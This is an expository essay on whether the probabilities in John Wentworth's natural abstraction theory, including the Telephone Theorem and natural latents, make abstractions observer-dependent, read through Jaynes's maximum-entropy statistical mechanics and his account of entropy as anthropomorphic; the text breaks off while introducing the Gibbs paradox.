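# Maximum-entropy probabilities and whether they make natural abstractions depend on an observer

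## Why does an argument about physics and abstraction need probabilities?

Natural abstraction is the idea that the physical world has a limited number of good summaries, such as the temperature of a gas or the position of a chair, and that many different kinds of mind will use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has developed most of the theory since about 2020. His explanation for the convergence starts from physics. Interactions are local, and noise wipes out most detail as information travels, so only a little information about anything is available far away. A mind that has to deal with distant things has only that information to work with.

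Wentworth states all of this in terms of probabilities, and he takes many of his examples and tools from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its particles. Physicists have long disagreed about what the probabilities in statistical mechanics are. E. T. Jaynes held that they describe an observer's missing information about the particles. If he was right, and if the same is true of the probabilities in Wentworth's theory, then Wentworth's argument, which seems to be only about the world, may partly be about what somebody knows about it.

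### Microstates, macrovariables and information

The *microstate* of a system is its complete physical state. For a gas in a box, in classical physics, that means the position and momentum of every molecule. A *macrovariable* is a quantity that summarises many microstates at once, such as pressure, volume or temperature. An enormous number of arrangements of the molecules have the same temperature, for example. It is easier to see how few numbers a summary needs when the object is solid. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Wentworth uses the water bottle beside him as an example. It contains roughly a mole of particles (about $6 \times 10^{23}$), but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, with a few more if it has a lid that opens.

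*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty there is in a probability distribution. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A coin is lying under a cup. If heads and tails are equally probable, the entropy is 1 bit. If heads has a probability of 90%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if heads is certain, the entropy is zero.

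*Mutual information* measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the entropy that $X$ still has, on average, after someone has learned $Y$. Suppose there are two coins under the cup, and they are glued to a strip of card so that they always show the same face. If "both heads" and "both tails" are equally probable, then a look at one coin removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. For two coins that somebody tossed separately it is zero.

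### The locality argument

Wentworth starts from the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A thing can therefore directly affect only its immediate surroundings in space and time, and it can affect anything further away only through what lies between. In the interview, he pictures a series of nested closed surfaces around the thing as spheres in four-dimensional spacetime, though he says the shape doesn't matter. The inside of each surface can affect the outside only through that surface. Statisticians call such a surface a Markov blanket. For anyone who already knows the full state of the blanket, the inside holds no further information about the outside.

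In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compares this to the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. In his physical example, somebody tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the original message, and successive layers of air pass it on. The air further out is cooler than the toaster, but anyone who knows how the temperature falls off can correct for that. Nobody at the far end can undo the effect of small air currents, though, because they are unpredictable.

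The original thing has state $M_0$, and the successive layers have states $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$. Each layer depends on $M_0$ only through the layer before it.

1. Information about $M_0$ can stay the same or shrink from one layer to the next, but it cannot grow: $I(M_0; M_{n+1}) \le I(M_0; M_n)$. This is a standard result, the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information is never negative.
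3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit (as long as it was finite to begin with).
4. Close to that limit, each further layer can remove only a sliver. Whatever information has made it that far therefore passes on almost perfectly.

The limit may be zero, in which case nothing about the original survives. If anything does survive, something must carry it without loss, and Wentworth's theorem characterises the carrier. Far enough out, there is a quantity $f_n$ that comes out the same whether one computes it from a layer or from the next layer along,

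$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1 in the limit},$$

and this quantity contains everything that the layer can reveal about the origin:

$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid f_n(M_n)).$$

That is the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth calls the first equation a "deterministic constraint", though "conserved quantity" works just as well. In the party game of telephone, the words get scrambled, but the length of the message might survive if each player keeps it the same.

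Layers can also follow one another in time. For a gas in a closed box, Wentworth takes each layer to be a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. Collisions scramble nearly everything about the early snapshots. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, so long-range predictions have to rely on them. Wentworth gives this as the reason it is natural to describe a gas by a few macrovariables.

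The equality need not be exact at any finite layer. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, discard the old ones, and repeat. No individual length passes down unchanged, but the averages of successive generations get closer and closer together. After $n$ rounds, the $2^n$ pieces together give as much information about the original length as a single measurement with an error of $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 2^{-n}}$. This error approaches $\sigma$ as $n$ grows, and most of it comes from the first few rounds.

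*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, illustrates the step from layers of air to minds with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could predict how the cat's position and direction of movement will affect it, but not how the movement of each hair will. An owl watching the same cat would need much the same facts, whatever it wanted from the cat, and that is roughly why Wentworth expects different minds to share abstractions. He told Filan that the mathematics does not yet address which minds would share them.

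The theorem proves less than the informal picture around it suggests. The proof takes $f_n(M_n)$ to be the conditional distribution $P(M_0|M_n)$, which is the best prediction of the original that anyone could make from layer $n$. One reader of *The Telephone Theorem*, in what he called an uncharitable summary, found the first half tautological, because keeping this prediction is enough to predict $M_0$ as well as possible from $M_n$. The second half is that these predictions eventually converge. Chan, Lang and Jenner give a formal proof of both halves, but they caution that the theorem does not show the surviving summary to be small, since everything would survive if every layer copied the one before it perfectly. They also object to the infinite limit, because it leaves out details that matter at shorter distances. The speed at which a gear turns matters to someone standing a few feet away,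 even though noise has erased that information at the distance of another galaxy.

The claim that *little* survives at moderate distances is a further claim about our universe. It is plausible, and people believe it mostly because of examples like the gas. In the theorem, $f_n$ is a probability distribution, though in the gas the energy can stand in for it.

### Natural latents

Awkwardly, the abstraction one gets from nested layers depends on where one draws them. Filan illustrated this with a house that has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Whether the layers preserve the cartoon or the heart rates depends on which direction they extend in. Wentworth agreed with this point. His later work mostly does without layers.

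*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts instead from a system with parts $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain the observations, as the bias of a die explains a run of rolls. Such a variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over the parts if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation*: given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent of one another, so that

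$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

*Redundancy* means that each part $X_i$ is enough on its own to work out $\Lambda$. In the exact case, $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$ for every $i$. Usually the condition holds only approximately, and the leftover uncertainty $H(\Lambda|X_i)$ is at most some small number $\epsilon$.

Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. The parts are chunks of gas some distance apart, each small by everyday standards but containing a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of them all, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk are almost independent of those in another, because chaos has destroyed any connection between them, and this satisfies mediation. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

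The complete microstate of the first chunk passes the mediation test trivially, because anyone who knows it can learn nothing more about that chunk from the others. But it fails the redundancy test, because it can't be read off from the second chunk. Whether the gas is above absolute zero can be read off from every chunk, but knowing this fails the mediation test because the chunks remain correlated, and a hot reading in one still makes a hot reading in the next more probable. Temperature carries enough information to pass the mediation test, but not so much that it fails the redundancy test.

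For two parts, redundancy amounts to $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1, the same kind of equation as in the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth and Lorell then prove when an agent can be sure that its latents are translatable into another agent's. Those proofs need additional assumptions about what the agents agree on.

### What the distribution is a distribution of

These definitions contain no observer, as Wentworth has pointed out. A reader of one of his progress reports asked whether a researcher who designs both the simulated world and its perceiver, using mathematics that humans made for human use, might just be seeing his own way of thinking reflected in the results. Wentworth answered that his key results do not explicitly involve an observer. He wrote that information at a distance belongs more to the universe than to the observer, as do the conservation of energy and the second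 law of thermodynamics. He granted that somebody has to write the equations down, but thought that this has little practical bearing. He argued that aliens with a radically different way of doing physics would still have energy conservation and the increase of entropy built into their predictions, perhaps only implicitly, because otherwise the predictions would be wrong. He expected even much of the internal structure to match, since the aliens would be subject to the same locality.

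This is a good answer to the worry about notation, because energy is conserved in parts of the universe that no human will ever see, whatever symbols we use to write it. An isolated system in a definite microstate has a definite energy, which we can calculate without assigning any probabilities. But entropy, as defined by the formula above, has no value until we specify a probability distribution. The same is true of mutual information, because it is a difference between two entropies.

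The value can change a lot with the distribution. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and takes the median (in effect, whichever face came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. They measure how much uncertainty about the first batch's median remains given the second batch. If Carol starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally probable, only 0.058 bits remain, so the median is very nearly redundant between the batches. Almost all of that 0.058 comes from the chance that the coin is close to fair, in which case the two medians are nearly independent and the uncertainty is about 1 bit. So if Carol had started out almost certain that the coin was fair, she would have got a figure near 1 bit from the same coin and the same flips.

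Now push this to the extreme. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that its exact microstate is given. The distribution then puts probability 1 on a single microstate and 0 on all the others, and every variable in the world is certain. Every entropy is zero, and for any $X$ and $Y$ whatever,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

When someone learns that both glued coins show heads, the mutual information between the coins drops from 1 bit to zero. The coins are still glued together, but seeing one no longer reduces uncertainty about the other, because none is left.

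The Telephone Theorem is only trivially true in such a world, because $I(M_0; M_n)$ is zero at every layer, including the toaster's own surface, so there is no information to fade with distance or survive it. Any variable would also pass both tests for a natural latent, because when everything is certain, it can be worked out from any part, and any set of parts is independent. The velocity of one particular molecule would qualify as easily as the temperature. The definition can pick out temperature only if there is some uncertainty for temperature to account for.

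Spreading the probability over many microstates is not quite enough either. The deterministic laws that physicists usually consider never take two different microstates to the same later one, so a complete snapshot of an isolated box of gas at any later time would in principle be enough to reconstruct the first snapshot exactly. For the energy to last while information about the details is lost, there must be either real indeterminism or a description that leaves something out. *The Telephone Theorem* relies on indeterminism, in the form of quantum uncertainty amplified by chaos. Chan, Lang and Jenner instead say that some information goes missing at each step through the influence of "other variables that we aren't tracking", so what is lost may depend on who is doing the tracking.

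Filan asked Wentworth where uncertainty could come from if the fundamental laws are deterministic, as they are under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Filan accepts. Wentworth first gave the example of billiards, where each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle of a ball. If errors of position grew at the same rate, an error of a nanometre would grow to more than a centimetre in 24 collisions, and a ruler can't measure to the nanometre. Filan objected that under these laws different starting states always lead to different later ones, so no states merge. Wentworth replied that the merging happens between the state of the balls and what a person observes of it, because many states of the table look alike to someone standing beside it.

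What, then, does it mean to say that there is little mutual information between a person and the balls? Wentworth proposed a test. Let Filan guess where the balls are, let somebody else measure them to the nanometre, and calculate the mutual information from how well the guesses match, provided that the guesses are coherent enough to imply probabilities. He also gave a more general reason why the uncertainty could never go away. A person is part of the universe and has far fewer atoms than the rest of it, so the states of those atoms cannot encode the state of everything else, unless everything else happens to be extremely simple. Filan wondered whether it might be, given that the universe is supposed to have begun in a state of low entropy, and the two of them left it there. (A low-entropy beginning is still compatible with a vast number of microstates, so it probably would not help a would-be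 perfect observer much.)

These answers are sensible, and the last one, the argument from size, is strong because it applies to any physical observer, not just humans. Still, each answer explains the probabilities by an observer's ignorance. The argument from size shows that every observer must be ignorant of a great deal, but not that they are all ignorant of the same things.

The distribution could also describe chance in the laws of physics, if there is any, or the share of time that a system spends in each of its microstates. On Jaynes's account, the *ignorance reading*, a probability over microstates describes what someone does not know and is not a property of the system. The theorems hold whichever of these is right, because they do not depend on where the distribution came from. But the claim that abstractions belong to the universe does depend on the distribution's meaning, so anyone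 who makes it needs to say what the distribution represents.

The locality argument uses mutual information to measure what survives at a distance, and mutual information is defined only for a probability distribution. The objection is that, on the ignorance reading, this distribution describes what some observer doesn't know. If so, observers who know different things might find that different summaries survive, and the argument would depend on an observer through its probabilities, even though Wentworth left the observer out of the physics.

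## How does maximum entropy turn missing information into probabilities?

The energy of a box of gas does not by itself determine a probability distribution over the gas's microstates, because infinitely many distributions are compatible with that energy. If a person knows only the energy, the ignorance reading therefore needs a rule for choosing one distribution based on that knowledge.

Jaynes found his rule with the help of Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, describes how Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton University library as a graduate student, and later ranked it as science's most important result since the Dirac equation. Shannon's entropy had the same form as a quantity that physicists already used for gases, but he had derived it without any physics. He proved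 that, apart from the choice of unit, it is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a few reasonable conditions. (One of them is that the uncertainty of a choice comes out the same whether someone makes it all at once or in stages.)

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, concluded that statistical mechanics could be a form of statistical inference. A physicist has measured a few macrovariables, does not know the microstate, and wants to predict something else. Jaynes proposed the *maximum-entropy rule*, which is to adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that satisfy the known constraints. A *constraint* is information imposed on the distribution, usually the expected value of a macrovariable. Jaynes described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other distribution that fits the constraints has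 less uncertainty, so adopting it means reasoning as if you knew more.

### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. In the version in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, someone tosses a die $N$ times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5. An honest die should average about 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face for the next toss.

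Plenty of distributions average 4.5. The blog post *maximum entropy* compares several of them, including a straight line that Jaynes himself considered, $p_n = (12n-7)/210$. Their entropies are easy to work out:

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fours and fives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three to six, equally | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
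| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 2.30 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 2.33 |

A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, so learning the average removes about a quarter of a bit. The distributions in the top two rows give some faces zero probability, which assumes far more than the report contained. The straight-line distribution fails if the average is above about 4.67, because the probability of a one would have to be negative.

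In the bottom row, each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face below it. To see why the ratio is constant, take a small amount of probability $2\varepsilon$ away from a two, and give $\varepsilon$ each to a one and a three. The total is still 1 and the average is still 4.5. If this move raised the entropy, or if the reverse move did, the distribution could not have been the one with the greatest entropy. To first order, then, the move must make no difference, which requires

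$$\ln p_1 + \ln p_3 = 2\ln p_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p_3}{p_2} = \frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

The same argument applies to any three consecutive faces. The straight line fails this test because it makes a two more than three times as probable as a one, but a three less than twice as probable as a two.

The general calculation uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under constraints. Let the possibilities be $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and let the constraint be that some quantity $f$ has the expected value $F$. (Natural logarithms are more convenient here than logarithms to base 2, and they change only the unit of entropy.) Attach one multiplier to each constraint and form

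$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \alpha\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i f(x_i) - F\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero:

$$-\ln p_i - 1 + \alpha + \lambda f(x_i) = 0.$$

Solving for $p_i$, and choosing $\alpha$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda f(x_i)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_i e^{\lambda f(x_i)}.$$

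The sum $Z$ is the partition function. The remaining condition, $d\ln Z/d\lambda = F$, determines $\lambda$. For the die, $f(x_i)$ is the number of spots and $\lambda$ is about 0.371, so the ratio of 1.45 is $e^{0.371}$. Each additional constraint adds a multiplier, and the exponent becomes $\lambda_1 f_1(x_i) + \lambda_2 f_2(x_i) + \ldots$. With no constraints, every possibility has the same probability.

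Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, also gave a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on Shannon's conditions. The possible sequences of $M$ tosses that average 4.5 can be grouped by how often each face comes up. For large $M$, the frequencies in the largest group are the maximum-entropy probabilities. That group is larger than the group for any other frequencies by a factor of roughly $e^{M(H-H')}$, where $H$ and $H'$ are the two entropies in natural units. The straight line has nearly the maximum entropy, but for 1,000 tosses its group contains tens of millions of times fewer sequences than the largest group.

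A real die may behave differently, for example if somebody has loaded it to land only on fours and fives. Jaynes claimed only that the maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely ones if the calculation includes every constraint that operates in the experiment. Critics have objected to the rule's treating the reported average as the exact expected value, which is much more reasonable for a million tosses than for two.

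### From the die to a gas

To get statistical mechanics, replace the six faces with the microstates of a gas and the average number of spots with the average energy $U$. Microstate $i$ has energy $E_i$, and physicists write the multiplier as $-\beta$, so the same calculation gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta E_i}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_i e^{-\beta E_i}.$$

This is the canonical distribution, which the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs had already used in 1902. As Jaynes tells it, Gibbs derived the distribution by minimising an average that amounts to negative entropy, but never clearly explained the reason for minimising it. Jaynes thought Shannon's theorem supplied that reason.

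The multiplier $\beta$ turns out to be the temperature in disguise. Suppose that two bodies can exchange energy and all anyone knows is the average of their total energy. There is one constraint on energy, so there is one $\beta$, and both bodies get it, even if one is a gas and the other is a block of iron. Having the same value in bodies that have settled down in contact is exactly what temperature does. To find the formula, compare how entropy changes with energy. In the canonical distribution, a small increase $dU$ in the average energy, with the energies of the microstates held fixed, raises the entropy by $\beta\,dU$. In thermodynamics, heating a body by $dU$ at temperature $T$ raises its entropy by $dU/T$. The two agree if

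$$\beta = \frac{1}{k_B T},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the units.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, $k_B T$ is $4.1 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A microstate with that much more energy than another is 37% as probable. At 600 kelvin it is 61% as probable, so the two microstates are closer in probability in the hotter gas. For a simple gas of single atoms, the average energy is $\tfrac{3}{2}k_B T$ per atom, so someone who knows either this energy or the temperature can work out the other.

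*The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) argues that the mathematics of the die and the gas is similar, but that dice lack physical properties that statistical mechanics needs. The mathematics also gives much sharper predictions for a gas. The best estimate for the next toss of the die is 4.5, but the standard deviation is 1.5, so the prediction is weak. For the bulk properties of matter, Jaynes puts the typical spread at about one part in $10^{12}$, because there are so many microstates and nearly all of the probability falls on those with nearly the same bulk properties. He said explicitly that the rule reliably predicts only quantities whose distribution is this sharply peaked.

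The canonical distribution also bears directly on natural latents. When two chunks of gas are far enough apart, their energies simply add, and

$$e^{-\beta(E_1 + E_2)} = e^{-\beta E_1}\, e^{-\beta E_2}.$$

So the chunks are independent given $\beta$, which is Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition with temperature as the latent. They attribute the independence to chaos, whereas in the maximum-entropy calculation the chunks are independent because no information about a connection was included. Jaynes made this a general point about repeated trials, arguing that we should not assume correlations between them if we have no information about any.

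Someone who has not heard that the two coins are glued to a strip of card has no constraints, so the rule gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, and the mutual information between the coins is zero. If they learn that the coins always match, the rule gives 1/2 to both heads and 1/2 to both tails, and the mutual information becomes 1 bit, even though the coins were glued together all along. Mutual information in a maximum-entropy distribution depends on the constraints and the list of possible states, and the physics affects it only through these.

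### The reference measure

Without constraints, maximum entropy gives every possibility the same probability, so the result depends on what we count as a possibility. Suppose we roll two dice and want the probability that they add up to 7. If the possibilities are the eleven totals from 2 to 12, the probability is 1/11. If they are the 36 pairs of faces, six of which add up to 7, it is 1/6. To work with totals and still get 1/6, we have to include in the calculation how many pairs produce each total.

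The *reference measure*, $m(x)$, does this job. It is the weighting of the possible states relative to which entropy is maximised, and the general form of the rule maximises

$$H = -\int p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

With constraints on the expected values of $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the solution is

$$p(x) = \frac{m(x)}{Z}\, e^{\lambda_1 f_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_2(x) + \ldots}.$$

Among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the rule picks the one with the smallest relative entropy to the measure $m$. If there are no constraints and $m$ has a finite total, the result is $m$ itself, normalized.

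Continuous quantities such as position and momentum need a measure $m$ because their possible values can't be counted one by one. Jaynes pointed out that the obvious formula, $-\int p \ln p\,dx$, can give different answers when people describe the same system in different variables. Including $m$, as in $-\int p \ln(p/m)\,dx$, keeps the answer the same because $p$ and $m$ change by the same factor.

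In classical statistical mechanics, Gibbs gave equal weight to equal volumes of *phase space*, the space whose coordinates are the positions and momenta of all the particles. Given the average energy, this weighting leads to Maxwell's distribution of molecular speeds, in which very few molecules are almost at rest. Experiments show that real gases follow this distribution. If Gibbs had given equal weight to equal ranges of speed instead, zero would have been the most probable speed for the same average energy.

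Jaynes called $m$, apart from a constant factor, the distribution that describes "complete ignorance" of $x$, and he admitted that the rule was incomplete without a way to find $m$. His method was to look for changes that should make no difference to someone completely ignorant. For example, two people might know nothing about how often an event happens, and their watches might run at different speeds. If they are in the same state of ignorance, each should assign the same form of distribution to the event's rate $r$ as timed by their own watch. The only weighting that allows this is proportional to $1/r$, which gives a rate between 1 and 10 per hour the same weight as one between 10 and 100. How far this method extends is disputed.

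### Reality and information about it

In the 1957 paper, Jaynes called the result "subjective statistical mechanics". He wrote that the usual rules of statistical mechanics no longer needed any physical argument to justify them, and that their results would be the best estimates available whether or not experiments agreed with them. He meant that a conclusion can be the best one to draw from the available information and still be false, as when a doctor makes the most reasonable diagnosis from the symptoms and the patient turns out to have something rarer.

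Jaynes concluded that when a maximum-entropy estimate keeps failing, the system must be subject to a constraint that the calculation left out. His favourite example was the failure of classical physics around 1900. Gibbs's canonical distribution gave the wrong heat capacities, and real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. On his account, the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, and the failure was one of the first clues to quantum theory. This gives maximum entropy a little too much credit, because discrete levels change the list of possible microstates rather than adding an expected value that Gibbs forgot to include. Physics has to provide that list before maximum entropy can assign probabilities over it. The failed predictions revealed that the list was wrong, but maximum entropy couldn't correct it.

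Jaynes had been arguing against treating something in one's own head as a property of the world, a mistake he much later named the *mind projection fallacy*. *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989) compares it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. On his account, a frequency is a property of the world that people can measure, while a probability represents somebody's information and can't be found by examining the die.

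Jaynes's example of the harm this does is sugar diffusing through water. In a dilute solution, each sugar molecule meets only water, which knocks it left and right equally often. The average velocity of every molecule should therefore be zero, yet sugar spreads from where there is more of it to where there is less. Physicists had found ways around this puzzle, but Jaynes thought they were asking the wrong question. He asked where a molecule had probably been a moment earlier. If there is more sugar to its left, it probably came from the left, so its estimated velocity is to the right, even though the knocks are symmetrical. He put this reasoning into Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and derived Einstein's formula for the rate of diffusion in a few lines. He argued that someone who thought of the probabilities as physical properties of the molecule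 would see no reason to change them because of what we know about the sugar.

In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes distinguished two forms of the fallacy. People may mistake what they imagine for a real property of nature, or mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. He argued that the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics makes the second mistake, because an experiment can show that nobody has found a cause for an event but can't show that the event has none. If he was right, the quantum uncertainty that *The Telephone Theorem* relies on is also missing information. But his argument shows only that hidden causes remain possible, and most physicists have not accepted his view. Even if quantum events are truly random, the probabilities we assign to an ordinary gas can still represent ignorance, because there is a great deal about the gas that we don't know.

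### Subjective but not personal

The word "subjective" invites a misunderstanding, because it can stand for quite different claims:

- Probabilities describe information rather than the system itself.
- Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.
- Probabilities may vary with personal taste or temperament, even between people who have the same information.

Jaynes held that probabilities describe information, so people who share all of their relevant information should assign the same probabilities. He rejected the "personalistic" school of the statistician L. J. Savage, which allowed reasonable people with the same evidence to start from different probabilities. Jaynes wrote that this "belongs to the field of psychology". He thought an engineer's opinion about whether a machine will fail should count if it rests on calculations of stress and wear, but that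 the analysis should then use those calculations. He called probabilities subjective because they describe a state of knowledge, and objective because they do not depend on the personality of whoever calculates them. He also called entropy anthropomorphic, which in his usage is compatible with this kind of objectivity.

The maximum-entropy rule puts the demand for agreement into practice, since anyone who starts with the same constraints and reference measure gets the same distribution. People with different information can get different ones. Jaynes imagined a Mr. A, who knows the expected values of some quantities, and a Mr. B, who knows those and one more. Suppose Mr. A knows only that the die averages 4.5, while Mr. B also knows that a quarter of the tosses were sixes. Mr. A gives a six a probability of 0.35 and a five 0.24. Mr. B gives a six 0.25 and a five 0.34, and his distribution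 has slightly less entropy, 2.27 bits rather than 2.33. If Mr. B had learned instead that sixes made up 34.7% of the tosses, as Mr. A already expected, their distributions would be the same.

Neither man has made a mistake. Their probabilities are observer-relative in the sense that they depend on what each man knows. For a gas, this means that two minds that know the same macrovariables and use the same reference measure must agree on the mutual information between any two parts of the gas, whatever their goals and however they are built. Minds that know different macrovariables may disagree about it.

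## What did Jaynes mean by calling entropy anthropomorphic?

Mr. A and Mr. B gave the same die different entropies because they knew different things about it. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, argued that a real gas or crystal also has no single entropy that careful measurement would reveal. In his account, thermodynamics defines entropy only for a *thermodynamic* system, which is a physical system plus a list of the macrovariables that somebody is working with. The same physical system can be paired with many different lists, so it can have different entropies.

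This is the background to his remark that entropy is "an anthropomorphic concept", a phrase he credited to the physicist Eugene Wigner. Jaynes was making two claims. The *statistical claim*, which he treated as already well known, is that entropy measures how ignorant people are of the microstate. The *thermodynamic claim* is that even someone who never mentions microstates should regard a physical system's entropy as a property "of the particular experiments you or I choose to perform on it", not of the system itself.

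*Illusory Decoherence* (2012), a paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics, accepts something like the statistical claim. It treats the quantum version of the entropy formula as a measure of a scientist's inability to represent a system precisely. But it leaves open whether the entropy of thermodynamics is also anthropomorphic, and it warns that anyone who says it is must take care to avoid paradoxes of subjectivity. *What is Information?* (2016), by contrast, extends Jaynes's remark to Shannon's entropy.

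### Ignorance of the microstate

The statistical claim rests on a formula that Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in the nineteenth century,

$$S = k_B \ln W,$$

where $W$ measures how many microstates are compatible with the macrovariables. In classical physics, $W$ is a volume of phase space.

A maximum-entropy distribution has no sharp boundary between compatible and incompatible microstates, so Jaynes defined one by starting with the most probable microstates and adding less probable ones until the region contained 99% of the probability. For a large system, the logarithm of this region's volume is almost exactly the entropy of the distribution. The choice of 99% hardly matters. A region with 50% of the probability would have an enormously smaller volume, but the difference between the two logarithms, per particle, becomes negligible as the system grows. Entropy therefore measures, on a logarithmic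 scale, how many microstates are reasonably probable given what someone has measured.

Jaynes described this volume as a measure of both the experimenter's ignorance of the true microstate, which he called the "subjective" side, and how much control the experimenter has over it, which he called the "objective" side. Someone who prepares a gas again at the same temperature and volume will get a different microstate in the region and cannot choose which one. Jaynes thought the description in terms of control was perhaps more pertinent, and he used it in his proof of the second law of thermodynamics.

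### The same crystal in two laboratories

Jaynes illustrated the thermodynamic claim with a crystal of Rochelle salt, which becomes electrically polarised when deformed. In one set of experiments, the experimenter works with the crystal's temperature, pressure and volume, and finds an entropy that is a function of temperature and pressure, $S(T, P)$. In another set, the experimenter works with temperature, one component of the crystal's strain (how far it is out of shape in a certain direction) and one component of its electric polarisation, and finds an entropy that is a function of all three, $S(T, e_{xy}, P_z)$. Jaynes considered it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without specifying the set of variables.

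The entropy is observer-relative here in the sense that it depends on the chosen variables. One list includes pressure and the other includes strain and polarisation instead, so neither function is a rough version of the other. The experimenters don't need to be ignorant of anything in particular, and they might be the same person on different days.

This claim doesn't need probabilities at all. In ordinary thermodynamics, people find a change in entropy by adding up heat divided by temperature over a slow, reversible change. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, pointed out that such definitions would be just as valid if atoms did not exist. But the result can only tell the experimenter how entropy depends on the variables that changed along the way. For a simple gas of $N$ molecules, someone who varies only the temperature and volume finds

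$$S = k_B\left(N\ln V + \tfrac{3}{2}N\ln T\right) + k_B f(N),$$

where $f(N)$ could be any function whatever. An experimenter who never lets molecules in or out can choose any $f$ and never make a wrong prediction. To narrow it down, one has to add something about what happens when $N$ changes, such as the requirement that twice as much gas at the same temperature and density has twice the entropy. That requirement leaves only a single constant undetermined.

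### Is there a "true" entropy?

Jaynes argued that a crystal of Rochelle salt has no single true entropy. He considered the objection that each experiment uses only some of the crystal's degrees of freedom, so the true entropy must be the one that uses them all. He answered that the search for this entropy would not end until we controlled the location of each atom independently, and that at exactly this point "the notion of entropy collapses".

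Boltzmann's formula shows why. Each extra variable that the experimenter fixes can only rule out microstates, so $W$ gets smaller or stays the same. If the variables fix the entire microstate, $W = 1$ (counting discrete quantum states) and the entropy is zero for both steam and ice. A longer list of variables may be more useful for some purposes, but lengthening it indefinitely doesn't bring the entropy closer to a true, nonzero value.

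Starikov (2010), in *Many Faces of Entropy or Bayesian Statistical Mechanics*, quotes this answer and objects that nobody can control every atom in practice. He therefore thinks it is still useful to look for the ultimately true entropy. He is right about the practical limit, but Jaynes's argument doesn't depend on anyone reaching it. It requires only that no incomplete list of variables is special. To defend a true entropy, Starikov would have to name a list and justify stopping there. The best candidate might be the list of everything people can manipulate in practice, but that list changes when somebody invents a new instrument. Jaynes's most detailed example is about such a change.

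### Two kinds of argon

A box has a partition across the middle, with a different gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix and the entropy rises. If both sides hold the same gas, its molecules also wander across, but the entropy does not change. Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the rise is the same for any two different gases, however similar they are, so it does not shrink gradually to zero as the gases become more alike. Physicists call this the *Gibbs paradox*.

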